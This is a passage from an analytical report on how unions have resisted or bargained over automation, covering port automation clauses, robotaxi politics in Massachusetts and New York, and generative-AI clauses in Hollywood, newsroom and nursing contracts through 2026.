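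Employers also wanted smaller crews. In *Problems of Collective Bargaining and Dispute Settlement*, Stowe describes a federal study of the ports that he directed in 1963 and 1964. New York's standard gang had 20 men, and the rules on some piers left six of them surplus during most operations. On other piers, employers still had to hire a harbormaster for cargo barges that seldom came. After a strike, the union agreed to cut the gang by three men and to let 250 checkers' jobs disappear as people left. Every man in the basic workforce was guaranteed 1,600 hours' pay a year.

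Each arrangement charged employers differently for using machines. The West Coast fund was a fixed sum, so once employers had agreed to it, they kept the whole saving from each job they eliminated. New York's guarantee required employers to keep paying a displaced man until he retired or quit. The container royalty rose with tonnage, but it was low compared with the labor saved. At 1960 West Coast productivity, moving about 9,300 tons took 11,088 hours of work. A container ship carrying that much saved about $42,000 in labor and owed $9,300 in royalties.

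A guarantee also requires a closed list of workers. New York had cut its dock workforce from 51,282 to 27,134 in the decade to 1962, partly because a public commission removed men who seldom worked from the rolls. In Charleston, Jacksonville, Mobile and Galveston, more than half of the longshoremen worked under 100 hours a year, so employers would have had trouble deciding who should get a guarantee. The South Atlantic and West Gulf ports agreed on a minimum gang size of 16 instead of a guarantee.

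### The strike of October 2024

The contract the ILA signed in 2018 already banned fully automated terminals. In June 2024 the union called off talks on the next contract, saying it had discovered an automated truck gate at the Port of Mobile. FreightWaves' *Does the ILA have a point in objecting to automation?* cites reports that the gate had been there since 2008 and that ILA members checked its work by hand.

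The ILA struck from October 1 to 3, 2024, ending the strike with a tentative deal on wages and an extension of the old contract to January 15, 2025. Automation remained unresolved, and in November the ILA walked out of talks again, accusing the employers of pushing semi-automated equipment (Angell 2024, *Zero automation tolerance*).

On December 12 President-elect Trump met the union's leaders and took their side. He posted that "the amount of money saved is nowhere near the distress, hurt, and harm" that automation causes (Boak, 2024, *Trump tells dockworkers union facing expiring contract that ports shouldn't install more automated systems*). The contract would expire five days before he took office. Presidents had used Taft-Hartley injunctions six times against East and Gulf Coast dock strikes by the mid-1960s, but employers preparing for a long strike in 2025 could no longer expect one.

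The two sides reached a deal in January, and nearly 99 percent of voting members approved it (Schuler 2025, *East and Gulf Coast Ports Avoid Chaos*). The top wage rises from $39 an hour to $63 by October 2029. The union got less on automation than Trump had endorsed, because the contract still lets employers install a good deal of machinery.

### What the automation clause permits

| Equipment | Allowed before October 2030? | Terms |
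|---|---|---|
| Terminals or container-handling machines "devoid of human interaction" | No | |
| Remotely operated cranes that load and unload ships | No | |
| New yard cranes, which stack containers on land | Yes, including by remote control | An ILA member controls the lifts to and from ships and trucks, with at least one operator per crane while ships and truck gates are both working |
| Rail-mounted yard cranes already in use | Yes | Existing staffing continues |
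| Automation or AI for clerical work | No | Technology that affects clerks' jobs must go to a joint committee |
| Other new technology | Yes | After agreement on staffing, or an arbitrator's ruling |

The ban on machines "devoid of human interaction" is narrow. An employer could argue that it doesn't cover a terminal where software runs the yard and a few office staff handle errors. The staffing rule for yard cranes matters more, because it stops one person from supervising several new cranes during the busiest hours. The contract sets a minimum only while ships and gates are both working and leaves staffing at other times open to negotiation, although City Journal, a conservative magazine, describes the rule as a promise to hire one longshoreman for every new crane.

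The union can delay most other technology and influence the number of jobs, but it cannot block the technology permanently. An employer must notify the union in writing before buying any. Local negotiators then have 120 days, a national committee has 30 more, the dispute must go to arbitration within another 30, and the arbitrator must issue a binding ruling within 30 days of the hearing. Not counting the hearing, the process takes about seven months at most unless both sides extend it. The sentence on semi-automated equipment that Fortune (2024) quotes from the previous contract mentions only agreement between the parties, not arbitration.

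A terminal that breaks the rules pays $10,000 a day into the local royalty fund, or $3.65 million a year. That equals the base pay of about 32 dockworkers at the current top rate of $54 an hour, so a machine that replaced 100 people would still be worth the fine. But if a terminal refuses to acknowledge a violation, the union may stop work, and a large terminal can't withstand a stoppage for long.

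The rules on clerical work are harder to interpret. The contract forbids automation, artificial intelligence and quantum computing for clerical functions, but it also requires software such as character recognition to go to the committee, which would be pointless if the ban were complete.

### California's permits and the 2025 veto

West Coast port employers have a contractual right to automate. The contract, as published by the Pacific Maritime Association, states that robotic terminals "necessarily" displace longshore workers, and it forbids the union to interfere with labor-saving devices. By the end of 2026, employers had made little use of that right. The Journal of Commerce (2026) reports that automation at Los Angeles and Long Beach has moved very slowly since 2019, when protests disrupted hearings on a construction permit for one terminal. Officials at both ports unofficially expect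 a terminal to have the union's support when it applies for a permit. Through the harbor commissions, the union has partly regained the veto over automation that it gave up in its contract.

It also turned to the legislature. New electric port equipment often comes with automation built in, according to The Maritime Executive, so public money for cleaner ports tends to pay for automation too. Senate Bill 34 would have barred, until 2031, the use of public funds to require or encourage automated or remotely operated equipment at Los Angeles and Long Beach, and would have put new conditions on pollution rules for the ports. Terminals could still have automated with their own money, but it would have cost them more.

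Governor Newsom vetoed Senate Bill 34 in October 2025. In his veto message, reprinted in the California Air Resources Board's *Senate Bill 34* (2025), he wrote that the bill would interfere with talks between the ports and air-quality regulators, but he took no position on whether automation is good for the ports. Olvera (2025), the ILWU's president, replied that nobody had invited labor to those talks and warned that the union "has a long memory". Newsom had already vetoed two bills requiring a human operator in heavy trucks. Environmental groups, which had no stake in the truck bills, opposed Senate Bill 34.

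### Do automated terminals move more cargo?

City Journal's case against the ILA relies partly on a World Bank and S&P Global index that ranks ports by how long ships spend in them, but the index is weak evidence for or against automation. No American port ranks in the top 50, and Los Angeles, Long Beach and Savannah rank last among the world's 50 largest ports. Los Angeles and Long Beach have automated terminals, and Savannah does not. Highly automated Rotterdam ranks only two places above New York and New Jersey.

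City Journal also reports that Rotterdam handles 13 million container units a year with fewer than 1,500 employees, while 3,700 ILA members handle 9 million in New York and New Jersey. The Rotterdam employee count appears to be the staff of the port authority, which is mainly a landlord. According to the same article, the Dutch dockworkers' union has 6,000 members across three ports.

In an undated statement on the ILA website, Dennis Daggett, the union's executive vice president, argues that promoters of automation compare American ports with transshipment hubs, where containers only change ships. A port that serves the surrounding country also handles thousands of trucks a day, as well as trains. He adds that crane moves per hour don't account for congestion at the gates, breakdowns, or the time people spend overriding the system. This is a fair complaint about comparisons with Singapore,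 but it doesn't apply to comparisons between terminals in the same harbor, or of one terminal before and after automation.

In 2018, McKinsey reported that the industry hoped automation would cut operating costs by 25 to 55 percent and raise productivity by 10 to 35 percent, according to City Journal. At terminals that had already automated, McKinsey found that operating costs had fallen by 15 to 35 percent, but productivity had also fallen, by 7 to 15 percent. Operators gave similarly mixed accounts to the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress. Automated yards stack containers more densely and keep people away from moving machines, but some operators found the equipment slower.

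Two studies of jobs in Los Angeles and Long Beach seem to contradict each other, but both can be true. A 2022 study by Michael Nacht for the employers found that paid hours at the two automated terminals rose by more than 30 percent from 2015 to 2021, against less than 15 percent at the others. Research by the Economic Roundtable for the union found that automation meant 572 fewer full-time jobs a year at those terminals in 2020 and 2021. If a terminal's cargo doubles while the hours needed for each container fall by a third, its total hours still rise by a third. The same cargo would have created more work at a conventional terminal.

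Jean-Paul Rodrigue, who studies ports at Texas A&M, told City Journal that automated terminals do not necessarily move more cargo but do the same work with fewer people. His view fits the evidence best. Automation also saves land, which matters a great deal in a crowded harbor. The weakest argument for automation is that it handles ships faster.

### Two people in the cab, two in the cockpit

The historian Patrick Allitt told City Journal that American freight trains often had crews of five into the 1970s, when one or two people would have been enough. Railroads reduced crew sizes slowly and paid the remaining workers well. In 2014 the railroad BNSF negotiated an agreement to run some trains with only an engineer, but members of the conductors' union voted it down.

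Rail workers have as good a chokepoint as dockworkers, but they can rarely use it. A national rail strike would do so much damage that Congress tends to intervene, and in December 2022 it imposed a contract that several unions had rejected. The unions have therefore defended the second crew member mainly on safety grounds. Federal regulators proposed a two-person rule in 2016 and withdrew it in 2019, claiming that the withdrawal also preempted state crew laws. An appeals court struck down the withdrawal in 2021. In 2024 the Federal Railroad Administration issued a new rule, effective that June, that requires two people on most trains. It exempts some existing one-person operations and lets railroads apply to run others. Railroads sued to overturn it, and a later administration could rewrite it without a vote in Congress because it is an agency rule.

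Airliners used to carry a flight engineer as well as two pilots. That job gradually disappeared after a presidential task force decided in 1981 that two people could safely fly a new generation of jets. U.S. rules still require two pilots on an airliner. Manufacturers have been more interested in reducing crews on long flights, which carry three or four pilots so that they can take turns resting. Under a plan that Airbus supported, one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other slept. A 2025 study for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency concluded that flying with one pilot at the controls of a current cockpit could not be shown to be as safe as flying with two. In the United States, the pilots' union had persuaded Congress in 2018 to drop a research program on single-pilot cargo planes. Passengers are natural allies for pilots because they are aboard the plane too, while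 few people worry about who is operating a crane.

### Parker's theory of which unions resist

Parker (2022) argues in the working paper *Adapt or Resist?* that a union's response to automation depends on how many occupations it covers. A union of typesetters bears the whole loss from a machine that sets type. A union that covers an entire plant also has members who will keep their jobs, and they may gain if the machine makes the employer more profitable. Its leaders also have reason to be cautious about fighting the machine, because if they lose, the workers who wanted the fight will be gone by the next union election.

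Parker tested this on two postwar cases, choosing each because other theories would predict the opposite result. The AFL-CIO and its industrial unions were strong enough to fight automation, but the federation's leaders welcomed it and asked for retraining, severance pay and early retirement. Parker read the federation's archive on automation, including a file of 182 documents. At nine days of congressional hearings in 1955, no witness from labor or business opposed automation.

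The other case was the New York newspaper typesetters, who resisted automation even though competition from television gave them good reason to let their employers cut costs. Their union first claimed the right to operate any new machine, then demanded staffing rules that made the machine uneconomic. It shut the city's daily papers for 114 days in 1962 and 1963, and in 1965 it won a veto over automated equipment. Parker's best evidence is the members' votes. They authorized the 1962 strike by 2,003 to 47, but a 1961 contract that allowed some automation lost its first vote and then passed by only 3,798 to 3,548.

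The comparison has weaknesses, some of which Parker acknowledges. Industrial unions also tend to be larger and to represent less skilled workers. The archive records what leaders said but not what members demanded of them. A federation does not bargain with an employer, so it risks little by welcoming machines. The typesetters' union belonged to the AFL-CIO the whole time.

Dockworkers complicate the theory further. Parker counts them as close to a single occupation, yet the West Coast longshoremen accepted machines in 1960. The ILA resists automation even though its contract covers clerks and mechanics as well as crane operators, and the mechanics would have more equipment to repair. It may matter more whether the employer's offer protects every current member. The typesetters gave up their veto in 1974 for lifetime jobs, and 96 percent of those voting approved. Rotterdam's dockworkers struck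 in 2016 and then accepted automation in exchange for job guarantees into 2020. The need to protect every member would also explain why mixed unions such as the one in Las Vegas hotels settle for less, since fewer of their members need protecting.

### Where the cargo goes

Workers who control a chokepoint have usually delayed automation and made it more expensive. The typesetters kept most of the new equipment out of New York's composing rooms for about 25 years, but one newspaper, the *Long Island Star-Journal*, closed for good when they struck it in 1968. They lost their leverage in 1974, when the *Daily News* learned to set type without them using the new equipment and the other unions crossed their picket line.

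Ports are harder to bypass because a new one needs deep water, land and public permits. Customers can still switch ports, but the ILA's contract covers the whole coast from Maine to Texas. New Jersey built a container port across the harbor from Manhattan and Brooklyn, and its share of the harbor's cargo rose from 9 percent in 1956 to almost two-thirds in 1970. Between the mid-1960s and the mid-1970s, dock work fell by 90 percent in Manhattan and 60 percent in Brooklyn, and rose by 30 percent in New Jersey. The ILA represented the dockworkers on both sides of the harbor, so it lost many jobs but kept its bargaining power and its royalty. The Teamsters had no such protection against new trucking companies.

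Shippers can still move cargo to another coast. Los Angeles and Long Beach worry about losing more of it to the East, according to the Journal of Commerce, and the ILA's crane rules could push some of it back west. Boak notes that Mexico is building a highly automated port. Daggett writes in the ILA statement that when a port becomes too expensive, freight "simply moves elsewhere". He is criticizing the rents the Port Authority charges in New Jersey, but his point applies equally to wages and crew sizes.

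Bridges wanted the two dock unions to bargain together in 1959 to close off that escape. They still have separate contracts with different expiry dates. The West Coast contract runs out on July 1, 2028, two weeks before the Los Angeles Olympics, and some people in the industry expect the ILWU to try to win back limits on automation. The ILA's ban lasts until September 30, 2030.

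## Taxi and ride-hail drivers against robotaxis, 2024 to 2026

Ride-hail drivers have little of the power dockworkers have, because they cannot block all of a city's trips at one point and almost anyone with a car can replace them. Most states treat them as independent contractors, like the lease-operators in trucking. Robotaxis could do nearly all of their work, and Alphabet's Waymo already sells driverless rides every day in Phoenix, Austin and San Francisco. Yet in 2026 the governors of New York and Massachusetts each dropped a plan to allow robotaxis after drivers and unions objected.

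### How contractors in Massachusetts got a union

In November 2024 Massachusetts voters approved Question 3, which lets ride-hail drivers bargain collectively without becoming employees. The state supervises the bargaining, since contractors who bargain jointly without that supervision can break antitrust law.

To represent the drivers, an organization needed signatures from a quarter of the "active" ones, meaning those who had given more rides than the median driver over the previous six months. About half of all drivers meet that definition, so signatures from roughly one in eight were enough. If the state had 70,000 drivers, the union needed fewer than 9,000 signatures.

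On May 22, 2026, Massachusetts certified the App Drivers Union, a joint venture of the Service Employees and Machinists unions. The union now represents everyone who drives passengers for Uber, Lyft and three smaller companies, according to the Massachusetts Department of Labor Relations' *Rideshare Driver Unionization*. Most American unions bargain with one company at a time, which lets nonunion rivals undercut the contract, as the new truckload carriers did to the Teamsters. In Massachusetts, a single agreement would cover every ride-hail company, so Lyft could not undercut Uber by paying drivers less.

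However, Uber or Lyft could use the law to force a vote on the union's survival. Since November 18, 180 days after certification, either side has been able to ask for a mediator. If they reach no agreement after 30 days of mediation, either side may ask for arbitrators to set the terms, but drivers must first vote on whether to go to arbitration or remove the union. Only drivers with at least 100 trips in the previous calendar quarter, about eight a week, may vote in that election or on a contract. The state must also approve any contract before it takes effect.

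Contract talks with Uber and Lyft began in August. On November 17, the day before either side could call in a mediator, drivers rallied in Boston for a first contract. Solis (2026) reported in *Rideshare drivers plan rally amid Uber, Lyft contract talks* that the two sides disagreed over deactivations, in which a company shuts a driver out of its app. Forry (2026) reported in *Uber and Lyft drivers rallied at Bayside lot for first union contract* that the union also wants higher pay and limits on driverless taxis. By the time of the rally, the union counted about 100,000 drivers in the state.

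A contract could not do much about Waymo, which is not on the state's list of covered companies and has no drivers to represent. Uber could promise not to offer robotaxis through its app in Massachusetts, but if the state later admitted Waymo, Uber would have to keep using human drivers while its rival did not. Uber has little reason to accept such a limit unless the law also keeps Waymo out.

Fong (2026), in *Two Paths for Rideshare Organizing*, asks whether laws like this one simply legitimize contractor status. California passed a similar law in October 2025 and Illinois did in August 2026. The campaigns say these laws cover 800,000 drivers in California and 100,000 in Illinois. British Columbia instead reclassified platform workers as employees, and 1,000 Uber drivers in Victoria won a contract in April 2026. Fong's concern is serious for pay, because contractors have no right to the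 federal minimum wage, and a California drivers' group estimates that drivers there take home about $6.20 an hour after expenses and waiting time. It matters less for robotaxis, because employees of Uber would have no more right to bargain with Waymo than contractors do.

### Boston's ordinance and the governor's bill

The App Drivers Union was campaigning against robotaxis almost a year before the state certified it. In July 2025 it rallied outside Boston City Hall with Teamsters Local 25 and other unions, and city councilors Henry Santana and Erin Murphy proposed an ordinance that the unions backed.

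Boston's proposed ordinance would bar commercial robotaxis until a new advisory committee had studied their effects on traffic and jobs. The committee would have to include the App Drivers Union, the Teamsters, the Greater Boston Labor Council and the local food workers' union (Reason, 2025). It would then advise the mayor on whether to allow the cars. Even if the mayor allowed them, each car would need a human safety operator aboard who could take over, according to Insurance Journal's *Boston Weighs Clampdown on Driverless Taxis in Threat to Waymo* (2025).

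Waymo's representative called this an "unprecedented ban" (Cristantiello, 2025, *‘Attack on our way of life’*). That description is nearly accurate, because a robotaxi with a paid operator costs more to run than an ordinary taxi. It also doesn't gain the extra hours that a driverless truck gets from traveling through the night, since a ride-hail company can already put another driver on the road whenever it needs one.

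The council held a hearing in October 2025 and put off a vote. The chair of the committee reviewing the ordinance said it needed more work, according to Claims Journal's *Boston Weighs Curbs on Driverless Taxis in Threat to Waymo* (2025). The council does not appear to have voted since.

The delay has not hurt drivers so far because Massachusetts already requires a licensed human operator inside any autonomous vehicle on public roads, as Willingham (2026) noted in *Uber drivers in Massachusetts just pulled off the biggest labor win*. The ordinance would matter only if the state dropped that requirement. An industry-backed bill would drop it and also stop cities from prohibiting driverless cars. The Boston Globe's *Driverless car policy facing union, industry traffic jam* reported that 25 states had passed similar laws, by Waymo's count. The unions backed a rival bill that would require a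 human operator in autonomous vehicles carrying passengers or goods.

In 2017 the Teamsters asked Congress to leave trucks out of a bill that relaxed the rules for self-driving cars. In Massachusetts they defended taxi work as well, because they thought trucks would be next. Michael Scarpa, a Teamster who drives for the delivery company DHL, asked the news site Boston.com, "when does it stop?"

The more important decision came in spring 2026, when Governor Maura Healey's administration considered including a driverless-car provision in the Mass Wins Act, an economic development bill. Her economic development secretary, Eric Paley, raised the idea with labor leaders, including the App Drivers Union. They rejected it in meetings in April and May, warning that it would threaten union jobs and spread to trucking and public transportation (Bennett, 2026, *Maura Healey drops driverless-car plan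 after labor pushback*). The administration left the provision out, and neither chamber of the legislature added it.

Wilkins (2026), in *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*, relays the Globe's account and gives the drivers most of the credit, but the Teamsters and other unions were just as opposed. The drivers had no certified union until late May, so they won mostly without using the bargaining rights they had been given.

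### New York's withdrawn proposal

In January 2026 New York Governor Kathy Hochul proposed commercial robotaxi pilots in her budget. Cities and towns outside New York City could opt in, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles would set the terms, and each company chosen would pay a $1 million fee. Hochul withdrew the plan on February 19, before either house of the legislature had issued its own budget. Her spokesperson said "the support was not there", according to Streetsblog Empire State's *Gov. Hochul Just Says ‘Way-No’ to Driverless Cabs* (2026).

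Labor unions, street safety advocates and the Independent Drivers Guild, a drivers' group that Uber supports, had criticized the plan. The Guild also backed a bill to ban robotaxis throughout the state. The New York Taxi Workers Alliance, which represents more than 20,000 taxi and ride-hail drivers and has often fought Uber, also opposed the plan.

The plan excluded New York City, where most of those drivers work, but the Alliance's leader, Bhairavi Desai, expected it to affect them anyway. She argued in Transport Topics' *New York Pulls Robotaxi Plan in Blow to Waymo Expansion* that drivers who lost work upstate would come to the city to find it. That seems plausible for Albany, but less so for Buffalo, which is more than six hours' drive from Manhattan. Desai also argued, more convincingly, that Waymo would not be satisfied with a few cars in Rochester when most of the business was in the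 city.

Any company that wants to test an autonomous system on New York City's streets needs approval from both the city and the state. Waymo had been testing eight cars there with a specialist at the wheel, but its permit expired on March 31, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani showed no eagerness to revive the test, according to Zipper (2026) in *Cities Like NYC Shouldn’t Fall For Robotaxi Hype*. Tesla has avoided the approval requirement by running its Cybercabs there with a driver and a system it calls "supervised", which needs no permit, according to Khalifeh (2026) in *Are Tesla’s Cybercabs racing past NYC regulators?*.

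### Where robotaxis run and who decides

By June 2026 Waymo was selling more than 500,000 rides a week in ten American metropolitan areas, according to *New York City has defeated Waymo* (Popa, 2026). The ten areas were Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta, Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando, and the list has probably grown since. All are in Arizona, California, Texas, Georgia or Florida, where state law lets a company carry passengers with no driver.

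| Place | Who decides | Situation in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | The state, at first by governor's order | Paid driverless rides |
| Austin, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio | The state, which bars cities from adding rules | Paid driverless rides |
| San Francisco, Los Angeles | Two state agencies | Paid driverless rides |
| Philadelphia | The state | Driverless cars on the streets, with little the city can do |
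| Minneapolis | The city council tried to | The mayor vetoed a human-monitor rule |
| Boston | The state, and possibly the city later | The state requires a human operator |
| Buffalo, Albany and the rest of upstate New York | The state | No driverless service |
| New York City | The state and the city, which must both agree | No driverless service, and Waymo's test has ended |

San Francisco is the most useful comparison because its transit and fire officials also opposed expanding robotaxi service. In August 2023 California's Public Utilities Commission, which licenses companies that carry passengers, voted three to one to let Waymo and its rival Cruise charge for driverless rides across the city at all hours. The commission did not need the officials' consent. In September 2026 the San Diego council was still asking for local control in a resolution, according to The San Diego Voice &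 Viewpoint's *City Council Passes Resolution Calling for Local Control Over Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

Philadelphia has just as little say over robotaxis. About 100 people rallied outside City Hall in May 2026. Waymo sent nobody to testify at a hearing where council members asked whether the city could get the company to promise investment or other benefits. A city official told them that state preemption had left the city without "the leverage to request any of those things" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

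Minneapolis got further when its council passed an ordinance that would have required a human monitor, paid at least the minimum wage, in every driverless car (Rogelberg, 2026, *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles*). If the California estimate of drivers' take-home pay is roughly right, those monitors would have earned more than many of the drivers whose work they were meant to protect. Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed the ordinance, and the council's 7 to 5 vote to override him fell two short of the nine votes needed, according to CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance*.

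### Why Boston and New York have no robotaxis

Weather and street layout, not just opposition from workers, help explain where Waymo started, but they cannot explain why governors withdrew permission. It almost never snows in Waymo's ten areas, and in July 2025 one of its managers told Boston's council that the company had not yet vetted its cars for snowy conditions, according to GBH. Boston's streets chief, Jascha Franklin-Hodge, also doubted that Waymo could handle the city's "chaotic" traffic. But a company whose cars cannot drive in snow can wait to use its permission. Hochul's plan covered Buffalo, one of the snowiest cities in the country, and Waymo was disappointed when she withdrew it.

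Money is another possible explanation. *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year* (Jefferson, 2026) reports that Waymo spent $1.1 million lobbying New York officials in the first half of 2026. Uber and a group it funds spent $13.8 million, and the group's political committee spent nearly $12 million more supporting Hochul's re-election. Uber got most of the insurance changes it wanted, while Waymo got nothing.

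The comparison is weaker than it looks because Uber spent its money on the insurance campaign, not on stopping Waymo, though Hochul may have been reluctant to annoy such a large supporter. Waymo's plan also failed seven weeks into the six months, which left the company with less to lobby for, so its low spending may have been partly a result of the defeat. Waymo does seem to have concluded that it needed local allies. In September, a group with funding from Waymo and a board of former officials began campaigning for robotaxis, as Jefferson (2026) reported in *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars*.

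Mayors had less influence than news coverage implied. Mamdani's opposition helps explain why New York City's test lapsed, but the governor's plan did not cover his city and he could not veto it. In Boston, Mayor Michelle Wu's officials were skeptical, but the state's operator rule already kept robotaxis out. Mayors can also help Waymo, as Frey did with his veto in Minneapolis.

The governors' own elections look more important. Hochul and Healey both faced voters in November 2026. Mark Fagan, a transportation consultant who teaches at Harvard, told the Globe that unions are "a pretty substantial voting bloc". Gavin Newsom, who vetoed the human-operator bills for trucks in 2023 and 2024, could not run for governor again.

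Union strength alone doesn't predict the outcome. California's union density is about as high as Massachusetts', yet California has two of Waymo's largest markets. The places differ more in the laws already in place when the fight began. In New York and Massachusetts, the law kept driverless taxis out unless someone changed it, so opponents only had to persuade a governor or a legislature to do nothing. In Minneapolis, they had to pass a new restriction and get it past the mayor. In California, state agencies had been writing rules for self-driving cars since 2012, and robotaxis had carried passengers for years before the state's drivers won the right to bargain in October 2025.

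Organizing by drivers, the Teamsters and other unions was probably necessary in Massachusetts, but it worked because existing law favored the drivers. The evidence for New York is thinner. Hochul's staff mentioned "stakeholders" without naming any, and the political strategist Jack O'Donnell was surprised that the opposition was strong enough to make her give in. Accounts of the withdrawal credit labor in general, so it is unclear how much transit workers contributed compared with taxi drivers.

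The victories also had drawbacks for other people. Advocates for blind people in both states say that human drivers turn away blind passengers, sometimes because of a guide dog. Carl Richardson, a legally blind disability official at the Massachusetts State House, told Boston's council that he had turned down jobs because he could not get to them. Waymo's cars also appear to crash much less often than human drivers. The operator rule in Massachusetts protects drivers' incomes partly at the expense of blind passengers, who are fewer and less organized than the drivers.

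### Do contractors lack political power?

The Massachusetts drivers show that contractors can have some power, even though trucking might suggest otherwise. In two years they helped win a statewide ballot measure, formed a union, and helped persuade the governor to drop a plan that her economic development secretary had proposed to them.

The drivers worked through politics. If Oliver and Marwell are right about lobbying, a large, scattered group should do better there than in strikes, and tens of thousands of drivers live and vote in one small state. The ballot law doesn't require anyone to pay union dues, before or after certification, so each driver has a reason to let others pay, which is the problem Olson described. Two large national unions helped by supplying organizers and money. Their other members, along with the Teamsters, had their own reasons to oppose driverless vehicles.

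The owner-operators who blocked the Port of Oakland in 2022 were also contractors, and they failed to get California to suspend a law that its legislature had passed and most unions supported. The Massachusetts drivers wanted the state to keep its existing rules, and the unions supported them.

Truckers could copy only part of the ride-hail drivers' approach. Federal law stops states from giving them the same bargaining rights, but they can join the Teamsters in lobbying for rules that require a human operator. Even if they win such rules, shippers can route some freight around a state that excludes driverless trucks, whereas a robotaxi cannot serve Boston without entering Massachusetts.

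The drivers have not yet tested their power against a governor who isn't about to face an election. Healey has won a second term, and in a late November report, a group led by Jamey Tesler, a former state transportation secretary, urged her administration to put the state transportation department in charge of overseeing driverless cars, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Getting ahead of the driverless era in Massachusetts* (2026). Her administration could bring the provision back in a later bill, possibly while the App Drivers Union is still bargaining for its first contract.

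## AI clauses in union contracts, 2023 to 2026

The App Drivers Union is bargaining for its first contract, but other American unions have been adding clauses to theirs since 2023 on generative AI, software that produces text, images, voices and video. Few go as far as the dockworkers' ban on fully automated terminals. Most let the employer introduce the software under certain conditions or in exchange for payment.

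| Type of clause | What the employer must do | What it may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Tell the union a set time in advance | Introduce the system when the time is up |
| Duty to meet or bargain | Discuss the effects in good faith | Go ahead if the talks fail, unless the contract forbids it |
| Consent | Get a worker's permission to copy a face or voice | Hire someone else who agrees |
| Pay for a likeness or text | Pay for the copy or the machine's draft as if a person had done the work | Use AI wherever it is worth having at that price |
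| Limit on replacement | Avoid replacing workers, or justify doing so | Leave jobs empty when people retire or quit |
| Retraining | Offer training for another job | Eliminate the old job |
| Severance | Pay the people it lays off | Lay them off |
| Human review | Have a person check the output | Employ fewer people to do the checking |

A union usually enforces an AI clause by filing a grievance, a formal complaint under the contract. If the two sides cannot settle it, an arbitrator decides. Most American contracts bar strikes during their term, so a union that thinks an employer has broken the clause normally has to wait for the ruling while the employer keeps using the software.

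### Hollywood writers and actors

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) struck for 148 days in 2023, according to DLA Piper (2023), a law firm. According to the guild's summary of the resulting contract, "AI can't write or rewrite literary material". A studio may still generate a script and hire a writer to fix it, so the headline of Showbiz411's *A.I. Banned* was misleading. This saves the studio little, however, because the contract does not count a machine's draft as an existing script. Rewriting someone else's script normally pays less and earns a smaller credit than writing a new one, but a writer who fixes a machine's draft gets the pay and credit due for original work.

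A company may not require a writer to use AI, and a writer who wants to use it needs the company's consent. The Roosevelt Institute's *A Call for Proactive, Worker-Powered AI Governance* (2026) overstates writers' control by crediting them with deciding whether and how to use AI.

The WGA's 2023 contract left open whether studios could use scripts to train AI. Members approved its renewal, which runs to May 2030, by 4,282 votes to 456 (WGA, 2026). According to the WGA's summary, the renewal requires studios to notify the guild in writing if they license writers' work to train a commercial system. The guild may then ask to discuss the licence, "including any remuneration for writers", but it did not win a veto or a fixed share of the money.

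Actors face a different problem because a studio can copy a particular person. Their union, SAG-AFTRA, also struck in 2023 and won rules on digital replicas. A producer needs the actor's consent, based on a reasonably specific description of how it will use the replica. If the producer makes the replica during a job, it must also pay the actor for the days they would have worked in person. For entirely AI-generated performers who don't resemble a particular person, the 2023 contract gave the union little more than notice and a chance to bargain.

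The appearance of Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated actress, in 2025 made it obvious that actors had weak contract protection against synthetic performers. The 2026 SAG-AFTRA contract lets producers use a synthetic performer only if it brings "significant additional value", a phrase that neither side defined, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*. *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger* explains that this value is judged against what a live actor or that actor's replica would bring. Since a replica can do nearly anything a synthetic performer can, the union expects few producers to pass the test.

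An arbitrator will have to decide what the phrase means. According to the summary quoted in The Executive Brief's *SAG-AFTRA ratifies contract with 91.42% approval*, damages will "not necessarily be limited" to what a human performer would have earned. That wording probably helps actors more than the undefined test does. If a studio that lost in arbitration owed only the actor's fee, breaking the rule would cost no more than obeying it, and the studio would keep whatever it had saved on sets, travel and shooting days.

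In 2025, video game actors won the right to suspend consent to the use of their digital replicas during a strike. Without it, a company could keep producing new lines in striking actors' voices, and the actors would lose the leverage that got them the consent rule.

### Politico's journalists go to arbitration

Journalists at Politico and its sister publication E&E News ratified their first contract in 2024. It requires management to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing AI tools that would materially affect job duties or could lead to layoffs. AI used in newsgathering must also meet the company's ethical standards and have human oversight.

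That year Politico launched two AI products without notifying the union. Live Summaries posted unedited text on the homepage during the Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate. Report-Builder wrote 500-word reports for paying subscribers, with citations to journalists' articles. According to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), the arbitrator found factual errors in both and ruled that Politico had broken the contract's notice, bargaining and oversight terms.

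He also wrote that AI as used there "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output". This part of the ruling will become outdated, because it concerns tools from 2024 and models have improved a lot since then. The terms on notice and oversight apply no matter how good the software is.

The union filed its grievances in August 2024 and won the ruling on November 26, 2025. After months of further talks, Politico agreed to shut down Report-Builder and not to bring back Live Summaries, as NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* reported in 2026. This is the clearest win for any AI clause so far. But Politico can still introduce another tool if it gives 60 days' notice, bargains and has an editor check the output. The clause also does not fix the size of the newsroom. The union reported more than 270 members when it announced the ruling and more than 225 when it announced the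 shutdown, and did not explain the difference.

### Twelve nurses at Montefiore

New York nurses went on strike at three hospital systems on January 12, 2026, and those at Montefiore and Mount Sinai ratified new contracts on February 11 (Fortune, 2026). If "artificial intelligence technology causes a diminishment" in staffing or undermines patient care, Montefiore's contract requires the hospital to meet with the union to "avoid those impacts" (Hughes, 2026, *Bronx Hospital Laid Off 12 Nurses*).

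The clause faced a test within months. Twelve Montefiore nurses did utilization review, which means reading patients' charts and making the case to insurers that treatment was necessary. When they returned from the strike, the hospital had them use a tool from the company Datavant. One of them, Marilyn Shuler, told Prism that the nurses thought the tool was meant to clear the backlog (*New York City nurses say AI is replacing them*, 2026). On May 28 the hospital wrote to all twelve that it would eliminate their positions in 45 days.

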